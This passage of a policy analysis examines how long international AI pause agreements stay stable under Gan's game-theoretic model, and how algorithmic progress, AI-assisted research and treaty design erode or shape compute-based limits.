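If two rivals have closed their plants, this kind of forgetting lengthens build time, but neither government can know by how much. NNSA discovered what it had lost only when it tried to resume production, and a foreign intelligence service could hardly have known sooner. The extra time also disappears once engineers solve the problem, as they did here. Skills usually fade over decades, as people retire, while AI methods improve within months. Build time is therefore more likely to grow during a long nuclear freeze than during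 an AI pause.

### Gan's agreement clock

In Gan's model of an AI pause, the follower's time to catch up shrinks even though both countries comply. They stop improving their models, so the gap between them stays the same, but their compute keeps doubling every six months as they add chips. Research has diminishing returns, so doubling its speed takes four times the compute. Each country's capacity for research therefore doubles every year.

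A follower that secretly resumed work would close the gap partly through its own research and partly by copying. Copying removes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. Extra compute speeds up only the follower's own research, so the doubling of research capacity in the first year cuts the catch-up time by less than half.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
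|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The two countries will pay for at most 0.056 findings per month, which is enough to deter cheating only while the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24 with more findings per month, but the agreement would then be worth less to each country than the 1.0 it expects from a race.

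For two countries equal in capability and compute, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a lead equal to the first 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive. After *d* months of pausing, a secret programme could gain that lead in

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months.

This gives a build time of 12 months at the start, 7.02 months after one year and 3.86 months after two. Voluntary cooperation fails at month 12.4, about half a year earlier than in the main example.

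Other changes move the date in both directions:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32 percent. Applying that reduction to the game lowers the risk under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 percent, which makes the agreement more valuable and cheating less tempting. A catch-up time of 5.44 months is then long enough to keep the agreement stable.

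Cheaper monitoring reduces the required time to 3.45 months. The calculation for this case ends at month 31.8, but cooperation does not fail at that point. Only 4.2 months of the pause remain by then, so the scheduled restart would come before a secret programme could catch up.

### Comparison with Plan A

Plan A's pause would last 60 months. If Gan's pause were that long and monitoring cost half as much, voluntary cooperation would end at about month 37 under the same equations. After four years, a secret follower would need only about two months to catch up.

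The comparison is loose because Gan assumes both countries freeze when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A would pause later, at the level of top human experts. Plan A would also hold both countries to the same limit, so the calculation for equal rivals may fit it better than the one for a leader and a follower.

Most of the inputs are assumptions. Gan takes the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, assumes the growth of compute and its effect on research, and chooses the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. The 10.6 percent copying rate comes from fitting the model to those inputs, not from measuring how quickly companies copy. Month 18.9 is therefore an illustration. The shrinking window is more robust, because it follows whenever compute keeps growing and makes a secret programme faster.

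The dates also depend on Gan's assumption that falling behind for a while is dangerous even if the leader would still finish first.

### What freezing compute would do

Freezing compute would remove the main cause of the problem in this model. Gan doesn't simulate a freeze, but if compute stopped growing, a secret programme launched in month 24 would be no faster than one launched on the first day. Solving the equations with no growth gives a catch-up time of about 15 months at every date. This is longer than the original 12 months because the follower would also gain no extra chips while catching up.

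Under Plan A, the total stock of chips keeps growing, so any hidden stock becomes a smaller share of it. This helps against a small secret project, and a freeze would give up that advantage. But growth makes things worse if a government turns its declared data centres back to research.

Knowledge could still spread during a freeze. Gan assumes that a compliant follower also stops adopting the leader's techniques. If the follower's companies kept learning what the leader already knew, but did no new research, the gap would shrink to 28 percent of its original size in a year. Even with Gan's usual growth in compute, a secret programme launched at that point would need only about 3.7 months to catch up, instead of 8.61.

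That kind of learning would be very hard to stop. ChinaTalk lists published techniques, espionage and conversations at parties among the ways Chinese companies follow American ones. Inspectors who can count chips can't easily tell whether an engineer has understood an idea.

### Better algorithms

Better training methods shorten build time even when the number of chips stays the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. They put 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. To measure the effect of compute alone, they compared models of different sizes that their developer had trained with the same methods and data. They credit the rest of the improvement to better algorithms:

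e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

Here 0.297 is the yearly gain from algorithms on their scale, and 0.168 is how much additional compute raises a model's score. The second number is uncertain because it comes from only three model families. Estimates across the three range from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction per year.

The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year on this scale. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that about 0.3 of those points would have come from better algorithms even if training compute had stayed fixed. A freeze might therefore slow progress by less than half, at least at first.

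Anthropic's experience also suggests that algorithms matter a lot. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them set performance records, and Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. At the training speed assumed earlier, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of that size or larger.

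backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on tracking compute. One reply concludes that Plan A's pause could not last as long as planned. Another points out that the strongest Claude models probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. A secret project would also need Anthropic's methods, not just its chips.

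A fixed limit can quickly lose its effect on small clusters as training methods improve. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs of 10²⁴ operations, which would take a private cluster of 16 H100s almost five years. The table shows how long the same cluster would take to train an equally capable model with later methods.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
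|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 20 months | 6.6 months | 2.2 months |
| Sixfold | 10 months | 50 days | 8 days |
| Twentyfold | 3 months | 4.5 days | 5 hours |

These times are based on the assumptions that research continues at its recent pace and that new methods help small training runs as much as large ones. MIRI's draft would try to slow research by banning some of it. On the second assumption, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. Davidson thinks this effect of scale makes little difference to how companies measure their progress from year to year. It could matter more for a hidden cluster thousands of times smaller than a leading data centre.

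### AI that does the research

AI itself may speed up the search for better algorithms. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said that AI led about 3 percent of the work of building a new Claude model in March 2026 and 26 percent in August, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). A secret project could still use this help during a pause that left existing models running.

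How much the help is worth depends partly on compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In a model used by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the speed of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI multiplied research labour by ten, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast with compute fixed, and ten times as fast if research compute also grew tenfold. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, credits AI with 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, but Tadepalli puts the share below half after counting the extra compute. On this view, limits on research compute would slow algorithmic progress considerably but not stop it.

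### Limits that tighten

As methods improve, a limit on training compute has to fall to keep the same models out of reach. If methods improve sixfold each year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²³ after one year and 2.8 × 10²² after two. By the middle of the third year, it would reach 10²², the level at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval for training runs.

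*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must cover more compute over time or start with a wide margin. A wide margin seems safer, since either country could block a later change. But it would restrict harmless work from the beginning, and inspectors would face more false alarms because smaller clusters are more numerous.

Domestic regulation provides a small example of tightening. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for regulating models from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. If progress is sixfold a year, that tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of it.

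Compute limits can't keep tightening indefinitely. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today and algorithms become six times more efficient each year, then in about six years a single consumer chip performing 10¹⁴ operations a second could train an equivalent model in a year. Limited memory would probably delay this, but *The Closing Window* expects compute limits to become unworkable eventually if algorithms keep improving. The limits can also miss improvements made after the main training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it.

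Governments could instead limit what models can do, which would not require an adjustment for every new algorithm, but capability is hard to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the exchange of data but points out that pretraining loss ignores later training, in which models learn by trial and error. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Limiting pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more of the later training.

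Another option is to limit how quickly one generation of AI can help build the next. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before using a new model to train its successor, and its chief executive proposes 60 to 90 days for frontier models. With a 90-day wait, there could be at most about four generations a year. Inspectors would need to know when a company had finished a model and what it then used the model for.

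### Reviews and endings

Regular reviews can catch a shrinking window only if the standard for detection tightens as well. At the start of Gan's pause, inspectors who find a secret programme within ten months are fast enough. A year later, ten months is too slow because the follower catches up in 8.61 months. With reviews every six months, the agreement would pass at month 18 and fail at month 24, so the two countries would need to find cheaper monitoring or plan a joint restart before month 24. Gan treats each review separately and doesn't consider how governments would behave if they could see that the next one would fail. They might start preparing to race early.

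A shorter pause could avoid the problem. If the pause in Gan's main example ended before about month 26, then for any breakout after month 18.9, the scheduled restart would come while the leader was still ahead. Halving the cost of monitoring would raise the limit on the pause to about 40 months, still well short of the 60 months in Plan A.

Restarting has dangers too, because companies would resume with more chips than they had when they stopped. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single laboratory and finds that the extra chips don't always make things worse. They let the laboratory pass through the later, riskier levels faster, so an early pause can reduce total risk even if nobody learns anything from it. In the model, a pause that starts after month 12.8 increases the risk. The benefit of an early pause could disappear if danger rises more than proportionally with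 speed.

Most proposals expect limits to end eventually, but few explain when. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviews treaties on weapons and the environment and finds none that lists conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members had not agreed on them by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

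This design provides for loosening limits but not for tightening them. Finke assumes a cap on training compute and accepts that AI would keep improving under it. At the sixfold annual rate, five years of algorithmic progress would be equivalent to raising the cap by a factor of almost 8,000, so the agreement would need a way to lower the cap during its first term. A known expiry date also gives companies time to prepare for a race, for example by stockpiling chips.

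Finke would let a member withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, which took about four months. Members would have to be free to respond before the outsider finished building, so faster construction would require a shorter notice period. But shorter notice would give the remaining members less time to respond if the withdrawing country itself planned to race.
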